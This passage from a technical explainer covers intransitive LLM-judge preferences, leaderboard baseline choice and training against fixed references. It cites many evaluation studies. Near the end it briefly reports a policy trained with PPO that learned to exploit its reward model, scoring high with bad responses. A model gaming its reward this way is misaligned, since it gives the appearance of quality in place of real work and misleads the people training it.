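A nonzero cyclic part also doesn't always change the order. Bradley–Terry scores add up in log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), not in probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C with probability 0.988. The split above gives a cyclic part of 0.104, even though no opponent can reorder the three. To test whether Bradley–Terry fits, the evaluator should split the log-odds instead, because their cyclic part is zero exactly when the model holds. In the running example, it is 1.15 on each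 pair, while the largest score difference is 1.05. Cells of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first because their log-odds are infinite.

Sampling error also affects the cyclic part. With ten independent verdicts per pair, the running example's 0.233 would have a standard error of about 0.08. Singh and Davidov's formal test adds up the squared remainders, weighted by the number of comparisons, and compares the total with the distribution it would have if there were no cyclic part. They built the test mainly for comparisons on a continuous scale, such as differences in ratings. For wins and losses, you can run the same check by simulating from a fitted Bradley–Terry model.

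### Re-rank the candidates against several opponents

The last test is to sort the candidates by win rate against each opponent and check whether the order changes. Sorting each column of the table is enough, because the win rate against a mixture of opponents is a weighted average of the win rates against each one. An order that holds in every column therefore also holds against every mixture. In the running example, a different response ranks first in each column.

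Klimenko proves that if all reference groups give the same order, there are no cycles, so a table with a cycle has at least two opponents that give different orders. The evaluator still has to check whether anyone would use those opponents. A reversal between last year's leaderboard baseline and this year's matters, but one that appears only against a model nobody deploys may not. Xu and colleagues found that rankings on AlpacaEval depended on the baseline.

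With 20 candidates there are 190 pairs to compare in each of 20 columns, so some reversals will appear by chance. A simple safeguard is to look for reversals in half the prompts and count only those that reappear at a similar size in the other half. This doesn't test opponents missing from the table, such as a policy that training hasn't yet produced.

### Where cycles come from

Real cycles can come from a judge who uses several criteria or who can't notice small differences. Klimenko names both causes, and they can combine to produce a cycle. For example, a reader might pick the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is noticeable and the shorter answer otherwise. Suppose A is the shortest and least accurate answer, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. The reader would prefer A to B and B to C if each difference in accuracy is too small to notice, but would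 prefer C to A if the larger difference between them is noticeable.

Cycles can also come from combining the preferences of people who are each consistent, as in the Condorcet paradox. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect on rankings in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. A Bradley–Terry method did about as well as one that allows for cycles when there was a single consistent voter, but did worse with three or five voters. Combining different prompts can have the same effect as combining voters. If three models rank differently on coding, writing and arithmetic, pooling the prompts may create a cycle that no single subject contains.

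Averaging over a model's samples can have the same effect even with one judge and one prompt. Munos and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about dice. Three policies each choose at random among three responses, which have these quality scores:

- Policy 1: 2, 4 or 9
- Policy 2: 1, 6 or 8
- Policy 3: 3, 5 or 7

The response with the higher score always wins. Policy 1 beats policy 2 in five of the nine possible pairings, because its 2 and its 4 each beat the 1, and its 9 beats all three responses. Policy 2 beats policy 3, and policy 3 beats policy 1, at the same 5/9 rate. The policies form a cycle even though the nine responses can be ranked from best to worst, and the one that scores 9 is the best choice against any opponent. Someone training a policy on this prompt could therefore ignore the opponent, but someone choosing among the three finished policies would have to take it into account.

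Some apparent cycles arise because the judge can't reliably distinguish similar responses. If it tends to pick whichever response comes first, it will change its choice between two similar responses when the evaluator swaps their order. Evaluators usually record such a pair as a tie, and these ties are often inconsistent with the judge's other preferences. For example, the judge may tie A with B and B with C, yet clearly prefer A to C. This pattern resembles that of the reader with several criteria, but it may only reflect a weak judge and a close pair.

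Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how much of LLM judges' inconsistency is of this kind. Six small judges compared 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The rate of strict cycles rounded to 0.0% for all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Sets of three texts with two ties and one clear preference were far more common, at 3.6% to 29.3% of all sets. Across the 12 combinations, the rate of intransitivity had a correlation of 0.928 with how often the judge changed its verdict when the order changed, which happened mostly on close pairs. Intransitivity was therefore largely another measure of indecision. The method partly explains the absence of strict cycles, because turning every contradictory pair into a tie removes many of the noisy verdicts that could complete a cycle.

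### How often people and LLM judges produce cycles

Singh and Davidov cite experiments on intransitive choice from 1969 to 2021, but note that researchers dispute how common it is in people. Most preference data can't resolve the question because each person judges only a few pairs, so a cycle in the pooled votes may come from disagreement between people rather than from any one person's intransitive choices. Chawla and colleagues found such disagreement in human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. Three different orderings fitted the answers best. One, which mostly protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of choices. Another, which favors doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the rest.

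Chawla and colleagues also ran the most thorough test for LLM judges. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, Moral Machine characters, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Nearly every combination of model and task violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than their simulated noise, and the violations remained when they held wording and order fixed. The violations varied widely in size. The average shortfall beyond noise was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, which is statistically significant but would hardly change a win rate.

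Rankings of whole chatbots look closer to Bradley–Terry. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) compared 20 models on the 80 MT-Bench questions and four paraphrases of each, using GPT-5 and a smaller open model as judges. Before any filtering, Bradley–Terry showed clear signs of a poor fit in two of eight subject categories under GPT-5 and in none under the smaller judge. It also predicted new comparisons slightly better than each pair's raw win rate did. These results suggest that cyclic preferences play a modest part in averages over many prompts, though they don't rule out a change of order between two close models.

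Published rates are hard to compare because studies define a violation differently. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a set as circular if A beats B, B beats C and A ties with C. Wasson and colleagues, in their study of moral judgments, counted a set of seven items as cyclic if it contained any cycle.

### When to treat a cycle as a real preference

A method that treats every observed cycle as a preference will learn some of the judge's noise. In self-play, for example, a policy could shift between three nearly equal answers because the judge has a position bias. Brocai and Becker's results suggest first checking whether the candidates are close. A cycle among close candidates is weak evidence of anything, but contradictory verdicts on a pair that people rank far apart point to a real difference between the judge and those people.

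A transitivity violation that passes a noise test can still be a judge's error rather than a preference. Cities have a correct order by population, so no cycle among them can be a preference, yet Chawla and colleagues found violations there too. Several orderings best explained DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers. The most common placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others placed it third. Sets that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. A second judge or a human check could expose this error, whereas more samples from the same model would only measure it more precisely.

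Discarding every cycle before testing whether the opponent matters removes much of the evidence. Filtering can still improve rankings somewhat. In each category, Huang and colleagues kept the half of their comparison tables with the fewest cycles, counting cycles that involve ties. The average rank correlation with Arena's rankings rose from 0.86 to 0.89 under GPT-5 and from 0.83 to 0.86 under the other judge. The filter helped in five of the eight categories under each judge but made the humanities rankings worse under both. Huang and colleagues warn that a judge with a steady bias can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which describes a similar filter for training data, lists the loss of valid preferences as a risk when cycles are genuine.

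Cycle counts are also a poor way to choose a judge. In Brocai and Becker's data, more intransitive judges tended to rank the texts less accurately, with a correlation of −0.61, but 12 data points were too few to distinguish this from chance. Consistency on pairs that people rated far apart was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.90. Gemma-3-4B's verdict stayed the same on only 22% of the reading passage pairs when the order changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their final rankings were about equally accurate. Pokharel and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3 8B had the best coefficient of consistency on all four of their datasets, but Qwen2.5 7B, which had the worst on three of them, produced the most repeatable rankings on all four.

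## Choosing the baseline model for a leaderboard

Leaderboards usually compare every model with a single baseline because this requires fewer verdicts than comparing all pairs. Ranking n models takes n − 1 match-ups against a baseline but n(n − 1)/2 between all pairs. With a baseline, adding a new model also takes only one match-up and doesn't change the existing scores.

*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model on the first version of Arena-Hard at $25. That paid for 1,000 verdicts, because the judge compared the model's answers to 500 prompts with the baseline's in both orders. Among 20 well-known models, 87.4% of pairs had confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

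AlpacaEval's documentation page, *alpaca eval*, lists that benchmark's two baselines. Li and colleagues name the single baseline for the first version of Arena-Hard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reprints results that show the two baselines for the second version.

| Benchmark | Baseline model |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, first version | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo |
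| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | o3-mini |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Arena-Hard's first baseline, GPT-4-0314, was strong, ranking fourth of the 36 models on the launch leaderboard. The second version's baselines are weaker relative to their competitors, with o3-mini ranking 12th for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranking 19th for creative writing.

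It can be hard to tell what caused a reversal in ranking when the prompts and the baseline change together, as they do between the two halves of Arena-Hard v2. o3-mini-high scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard prompts (66.1% to 51.1%) but lower on creative writing (55.5% to 75.7%). Perhaps o3-mini-high is better at solving problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash is better at writing prose, but the change of baseline may also have contributed.

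Arena-Hard fits a Bradley–Terry model to its verdicts and then converts each score back into a win rate against the baseline. The ranking still depends on the baseline, because when a model has faced only one opponent, its fitted score is the log-odds of its win rate against that opponent.

### Rankings with each of 20 models as the baseline

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the baseline matters on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair among 20 models on the benchmark's 805 instructions, judging each pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four preference probabilities, then produced 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline.

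Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same rank. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are. If one model falls from third to eighth, the five models that overtake it also change rank, even though their order relative to one another stays the same. Some models will also have changed rank by chance, because a win rate near 50% over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

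Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models in these results, but the baseline can matter without a cycle, as the earlier example with a second-placed Condorcet winner showed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% against each other. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. A leaderboard with Claude 3 Opus as its baseline would therefore put GPT-4 Turbo four points ahead of GPT-4o. When Xu and colleagues used one verdict per comparison, in random order, they did find a cycle, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

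#### How often single verdicts were inconsistent

Xu and colleagues measured intransitivity on individual instructions in two ways. The first, the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT), is the share of instructions on which the pairwise verdicts among three models don't fit any ranking. A preference probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, so a set in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, is non-transitive.

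The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), uses the probabilities themselves:

1. Convert two of the three preference probabilities to log-odds.
2. Add or subtract them to predict the third, as the Bradley–Terry model would.
3. Measure the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match.
4. Repeat for the other two pairs and average the three results.

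SNTD tests whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. It can be above zero even when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, in which case no choice of baseline would change the models' order.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, PNT was 4.0% for three models of very different strength and 8.5% for three of similar strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% in all four sets of models tested. Most of the intransitive cases depended on the rule for ties. Without the tie band, PNT fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and to 2.0% or less for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This agrees with Brocai and Becker's finding that strict cycles are rare and that most intransitivity comes from indecision over close pairs.

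Position bias accounted for nearly all the intransitivity among the three similar models. On 217 of the 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences in all three comparisons stayed the same when the responses were swapped, and only one of those instructions was non-transitive. On the other 588, where the order changed at least one preference, 67 were non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but here the evidence for another cause is a single instruction. The evidence was somewhat stronger when the judge was told to reason first, follow a checklist and consider declaring a tie. With that prompt, 10 of the 181 instructions without position effects were non-transitive.

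Position bias can affect the top of a leaderboard. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that correcting for position, response length and judges' treatment of models from their own family changed which model came first. Showing each pair in both orders helps if the judge is good enough. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it cut non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with random order. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it slightly increased them because averaging two contradictory verdicts produced many ties.

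#### What a full tournament added

Xu and colleagues also ranked the models with a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They compared this ranking with the ranking from votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

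With AlpacaEval's correction for response length, the correlation was 82.1% for the published AlpacaEval ranking and 86.3% for the tournament. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the tournament reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13. Without the length correction, it reduced the number from 35 to 30. The length correction alone therefore fixed 18 pairs, while the tournament fixed four or five. The tournament also used many more verdicts per model, so some of its gain may come from lower noise rather than from removing the baseline.

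### Mid-ranked baselines recovered the full ranking best

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard v2. They did this with each of five open-weight judges, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They compared the ranking each baseline produced with the human ranking from Arena and with the full ranking, a Bradley–Terry fit to the same judge's verdicts on all pairs of models.

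Baselines near the middle of the field recovered the full ranking better than those at either end. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B had the highest Kendall correlation with the full ranking, at 0.957, and o3 had the lowest, at 0.818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, of which 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline and 21 with o3. o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline for all five judges, whether the target was the full ranking or the human one.

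A smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval gave a similar result. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B reached 0.964, while Falcon 40B, a weak model, reached only 0.600. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.782.

The drop from the best baseline to the worst in the paper's summary table often differs from the drop calculated from its results for individual baselines.

| Judge | Drop against full ranking: individual results | Drop against full ranking: summary | Drop against human ranking: individual results | Drop against human ranking: summary |
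|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.257 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.286 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.164 | 0.147 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.147 | 0.130 | 0.162 | 0.181 |

The headline drops are 0.30 against the human ranking and 0.19 against the full ranking. They match the largest values in the summary columns, which come from GPT-OSS 20B for the human ranking and GPT-OSS 120B for the full ranking. In the individual results, however, the largest drop against the full ranking is 0.286. By either figure, a bad baseline makes the leaderboard considerably worse, but any single figure needs to be reported with its judge and target ranking.

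Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The correlation between the judges' full rankings and the human ranking ran from 0.333 to 0.514, and that difference of 0.181 is no larger than the drops in the last column. Comparing extremes is a little unfair, because there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and o3 was an outlier. But the standard deviations were also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges. Changing the judge can move individual models a long way. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate against the same baseline rose from 46.8% to 63.6%.

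#### Why an extreme baseline wastes verdicts

Comparing two models with the baseline on a prompt helps to rank them only if they get different verdicts. If both lose to the baseline, for example, the prompt gives no information about which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a baseline's informativeness as the share of cases, over all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two verdicts differ.

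Suppose verdicts are simply wins or losses and a fraction p of the models beat the baseline on a given prompt. With many models, the share of pairs with different verdicts is about

$$2p(1-p)$$

When the only verdicts are a win or a loss against the baseline, the share of model pairs that get different verdicts on a prompt is at most 50%, which happens when half the models win. It falls to 18% when 90% win or 90% lose. Arena-Hard's five possible verdicts allow somewhat higher values because they also distinguish large wins from small ones.

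With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 was the least informative of the 22 models, at 45%. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. o3-mini, Arena-Hard v2's actual baseline for hard prompts, was the most informative, at 61%. It also recovered the full ranking well, with a correlation of at least 0.92 under four of the judges and 0.853 under the fifth.

Lower informativeness means that the benchmark needs more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a one-sided sign test, which looks only at prompts where two models get different verdicts and checks whether one model does better more often than chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the test needs the following:

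| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts at 61% informative | Total prompts at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The 55% here is how often the better model has the better result when the two models' results against the baseline differ, not its win rate against the baseline. Arena-Hard v2, with 750 prompts, is too small to detect 55% reliably. By the same calculation, it can detect about 56% with the best baseline and 57% with o3 as the baseline. At 54% informativeness, a test that uses the size of each win needs 930 prompts instead of 1,143, which is still more than 750.

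These calculations are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that they could separate 87.4% of model pairs. A single baseline with several hundred prompts is enough to separate models of clearly different strength, but often not enough to separate neighbors at the top of a leaderboard, which are usually the models readers want to compare.

### Intransitive judgments or one-sided comparisons?

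Both studies found that changing the baseline changes the ranking, but they explain it differently. Xu and colleagues attribute it to intransitive judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute it mostly to one-sided comparisons, which leave too few informative verdicts. Using more prompts would fix the shortage of informative verdicts but not the intransitivity.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cyclic inconsistency among LLM judges as pervasive, but the results here suggest it isn't the main reason some baselines do badly. Xu and colleagues found it most among models of similar strength. If it were the main problem, a mid-ranked baseline should do worst, since more models are close to it in strength, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it does best. Informativeness also accounted for 59% of the variation between baselines in how well they recovered DeepSeek-V3's full ranking.

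Too few informative verdicts can't be the whole explanation either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B were almost equally informative, at 57.8% and 57.6%, but the rankings against them put 5 and 18 pairs in the wrong order, respectively. The o3 results are even harder to explain this way. The average baseline was 57% informative, so 750 prompts against o3 should give about as many informative verdicts as 600 against the average baseline. With about 600 prompts, the average baseline's ranking matched the human ranking nearly as well as the full ranking did. The ranking against o3 matched it much less closely, even with all 750 prompts.

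A third possibility is that the baseline changes the ranking even though the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt and there are unlimited prompts. Suppose each answer has a quality score and the judge always picks the higher one. Model X scores 9 on 30% of prompts and 3 on the rest, while model Y always scores 6. Against a strong baseline that always scores 8, X wins 30% of the time and Y never wins. Against a baseline that always scores 5, X still wins 30% of the time, but Y always wins. Switching to the weaker baseline therefore moves the advantage from the occasionally excellent model to the reliable one. This may partly explain what happened with o3, because its ranking depends mostly on the third of the prompts where some other model could beat it.

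Three checks would help to separate these explanations:

- Rank the models against the same baseline on two random halves of the prompts, then against different baselines on the two halves. If the rankings agree equally well in both cases, noise is enough to explain the differences. If changing the baseline lowers the agreement, the baseline has an effect of its own.
- Simulate a judge without intransitivity, as in the earlier test for cycles, and recalculate each baseline's correlation with the full ranking. Any drop for o3 in the simulation comes from one-sidedness. A larger drop in the real data needs another explanation.
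- Look for inconsistent verdicts on single prompts, using both orders and repeated calls. If they are rare but the baseline still has an effect, the likely cause is the mix of prompts, as with X and Y.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 verdicts, so someone could run at least the first two checks without paying for new ones.

### Alternatives to a single baseline

#### A mid-ranked baseline

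A mid-ranked baseline costs no more to use than an extreme one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that the middle depends on which models are being ranked. In a comparison of five leading models, the baseline should be about as strong as they are. A baseline in the middle this year will be near the bottom once enough better models join the leaderboard.

Whoever runs the leaderboard can estimate how informative a baseline is before paying for the full evaluation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this with 10 prompts. Their estimates had a correlation with the full-benchmark values of above 0.86 with at least three models and above 0.91 with at least eight. The pilot also reliably identified the worst baselines.

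#### Several baselines

*WildBench* (2024) compares each model with three baselines, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B, on 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. Lin, Deng and colleagues chose a strong, a middling and a weak baseline because they thought using only one would give noisy and biased results. A model earns 1 point for a much better answer, half a point for a slightly better one and nothing for a tie, and loses the same amounts for worse answers. Its final score is the average over the three baselines, multiplied by 100.

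Their separate scores contain some reversals:

| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3 8B SimPO | −22.5 | 18.9 | 45.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −31.6 | 19.4 | 33.9 | 7.2 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks above Llama 3 70B, and Claude 3 Sonnet above Llama 3 8B SimPO, only when the baseline is Claude 3 Haiku. Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but both reversals favor a Claude model when the baseline is another Claude model. Similarly, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the three top models in their data did especially well against others from their own families. They speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by comparing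 them with their own earlier or smaller ones. Where possible, it seems prudent to take the baseline from a family that isn't competing for the top places.

An average over three baselines is still a score against a particular opponent, an even mixture of the three. The average matched Arena's ratings no better than the middle baseline, Claude 3 Haiku, did alone. Among 14 models, the Pearson correlation between WildBench scores and Arena's ratings was 0.974 with Claude 3 Haiku as the baseline, 0.973 with the average of all three, 0.965 with Llama 2 70B and 0.961 with GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are too small to recommend one option over another. Using several baselines lets a reader see when they disagree, but Lin and colleagues put the cost at three to four times that of having the judge score each answer on its own.

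Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen baselines steadily improved agreement with the full ranking. But even a single random baseline agreed with it better on average (about 0.9) than the strongest model did when used as the baseline (0.82). It therefore makes sense to avoid a bad baseline first, since adding more baselines requires more comparisons.

#### A tournament

A round-robin tournament doesn't need a baseline, but it is expensive. Xu and colleagues propose a cheaper version called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

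1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a rank, on every prompt.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the results so far.
3. Choose the next opponent from those it hasn't met, picking the one with the closest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

When 64 models are already ranked, SWIM compares a new model with only six of them. In repeated trials with random subsets of the 20 models, SWIM matched Arena's ranking almost as well as the round-robin did, and both did better than AlpacaEval. Most of SWIM's comparisons are also between models of similar strength, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the most informative.

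*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary search instead. It compares a new model first with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on, before comparing it more closely with its neighbors. The resulting ranking of 66 models had a rank correlation of up to 97% with Arena's. However, the method also used the competing models as judges and selected the prompts, so the correlation is only weak evidence about the effect of the tournament format alone.

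Both methods match different models against different opponents and rely on a single score per model to make the results comparable. A model that does unusually well against the few opponents it meets will be ranked too high. Binary search is especially vulnerable to this, because one misleading early result sends the model to the wrong half of the list, and the comparison with neighbors may not correct the error.

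#### Ratings that resist duplicates

Even a full round-robin has an opponent distribution, which is the set of models that entered. Suppose A, B and C in the running example are models. B has the highest average win rate in a tournament between the three. If A's developer enters two more copies of A, the average win rates against all five entrants, counting a model against itself as 0.5, become 0.52 for A, 0.48 for C and 0.46 for B. A moves from second to first without improving, because B now faces three copies of A, which usually beats it.

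Repeated prompts can distort a ranking in the same way. Liu and colleagues showed this with 17 models and Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly and calculated Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first before they added any copies and well down the list after they added 250.

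Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a game between three players. One player picks a prompt, and the other two each pick a model. The first model player tries to win the comparison, and the second tries to prevent that. The prompt player earns more when the two models' answers differ more in quality. Liu and colleagues find an equilibrium of this game and rate each model by how well it would do against the other players' equilibrium choices. To keep duplicates from affecting which equilibrium they select, they measure how similar the options are and make identical ones share the weight of a single option.

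Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first under these ratings even with 500 duplicate prompts added. Before Liu and colleagues added any duplicates, the equilibrium and Elo rankings differed only by a place or two for a few models. They duplicated only prompts, although the method should also handle duplicate models. Like a round-robin, it needs verdicts on every pair of models for every prompt, and they expect difficulty beyond tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts. It can also leave top models tied, and one of their two versions tied the first three. These ratings make most sense for an open leaderboard where anyone can submit models or prompts. For a private comparison of known models, removing the duplicates by hand is simpler.

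### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Most of this procedure follows the recommendations of Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

1. Check whether you need a baseline. To find out whether a new method improves on an old one, compare the two directly. With three models, comparing all the pairs takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline.
2. For a longer ranking, use an existing leaderboard to shortlist a few models from the middle of your field. Leave out the strongest and weakest, and prefer a family that has no model near the top.
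3. Run a pilot with 10 prompts and at least eight models, showing the judge each pair in both orders. Calculate the informativeness of each shortlisted baseline and keep the best one or two.
4. Work out how many prompts you need. Divide 617 by the informativeness to detect a 55% share of informative prompts, or 153 to detect a 60% share. If you can't afford that many, report close models as tied.
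5. Compare the leading models with one another directly. Five models form only 10 pairs, and these are the pairs for which the baseline ranking is least reliable. If the direct results contradict the ranking, publish both.
6. Report the exact version of the baseline, its informativeness, the judge, the number of prompts, and how you handled order, ties and length. Such choices can matter as much as the baseline. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), merely asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%.
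7. When newer models leave the baseline near the bottom of the list, replace it and rerun all the models you still want to rank. Scores against the old and new baselines don't belong in the same column.

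## Training against a fixed reference response

A leaderboard's baseline affects how finished models rank. In training, the opponent also affects what the model learns to write. With a fixed reference, the policy earns a reward for beating the same stored response to a prompt each time:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to a prompt.
2. A judge compares each response with the stored reference for that prompt.
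3. The response earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
4. The training algorithm makes a response more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its anchor.

The average reward is the policy's win rate against the reference, so training moves the policy toward the best response to that one opponent. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward in step 4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict it, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

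A reward model can replace the judge. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) score the response and the reference separately, then use the Bradley–Terry win probability as the reward. This gives the policy a graded reward between 0 and 1 instead of a win or a loss.

### A reference that is too weak or too strong gives little signal

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can write two responses, one scoring 4 and one scoring 6. How much their win rates differ depends on the reference:

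| Reference's score | Win rate of the response scoring 4 | Win rate of the response scoring 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |

The second response is better by the same amount in every row, but the difference is easy to see only against the middle reference. When two responses have similar scores, the gap in their win rates is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap in their scores, where p is their win rate. That factor is 0.25 at a 50% win rate, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.02 at 98%.

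A small gap also takes more verdicts to detect. The judge would have to compare each response with the weakest reference about 335 times for the gap to reach two standard errors, but only 8 times with the middle one.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response wins or every response loses, because none of them differs from the average. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about math problems, where each answer is right or wrong. They also note that the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures:

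$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With eight responses per group and no ties, 99% of groups contain both wins and losses when the policy wins half the time, 57% when it wins 90% of the time, and 15% when it wins 98% of the time.

The target doesn't have to be exactly 50%. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared training on prompts that the starting policy passed 10–30%, 20–50% or 40–60% of the time. The 20–50% band scored highest on both halves of Arena-Hard, with 71.2 on hard prompts and 39.5 on creative writing, against 70.3 and 37.1 for the 40–60% band. On a legal benchmark, the 40–60% band scored highest, with 42.9 against 41.3. The 10–30% band was weakest on Arena-Hard, but it also had less than half as much training data.

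Fu and colleagues tested a setup similar to using a reference that is too strong. They shifted the reward curve so that the policy started on the curve's flat lower part, where the slope was nearly 700 times smaller than with their usual reward. The policy improved slowly at first and later learned to exploit the reward model.

However, some loss of signal at the top can be useful. In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, a small model trained with PPO on raw reward-model scores won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with its starting point, because it had learned to get high scores with bad responses. When the reward was the win probability instead, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 70.8%. A win probability can't exceed 1, so a response with an absurdly high score receives little more reward than a good one. The method mainly prevented collapse, and Fu and colleagues say it had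 a limited effect on the quality of the best checkpoint.

### Why the KL penalty makes a small gap matter

Without a KL penalty and with unlimited verdicts, the size of the gap wouldn't matter. The response scoring 6 has the higher win rate against all three references, so the best policy would always give it.

When training penalizes the policy for moving away from its anchor, how far the policy moves depends on the gap in win rate. Under the formula given earlier, training multiplies the anchor's odds of one response over another by e raised to the gap divided by τ, the penalty strength. If τ = 0.1 and the anchor gives the two responses equally often, the policy gives the better response 54% of the time when trained against the reference scoring 0 and 99% of the time when trained against the reference scoring 5.

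A weaker penalty would fix this but would also let the policy respond more to errors in the verdicts. GRPO's usual step of dividing rewards by their spread within the group has a similar drawback. It enlarges small gaps, but when the responses in a group get nearly equal scores, it also enlarges the judge's noise, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArenaRL*.

This loss of signal is separate from intransitive preferences. In the Bradley–Terry example, the same response has the highest win rate against every reference, and a poorly matched reference only makes the policy learn that response slowly or incompletely. In the running example, replacing reference A with reference C changes the best response from C to B. A developer can tell the two problems apart by ranking a few responses against each reference, because a loss of signal changes the gaps between their win rates but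 not their order.

### Using the starting policy as the reference

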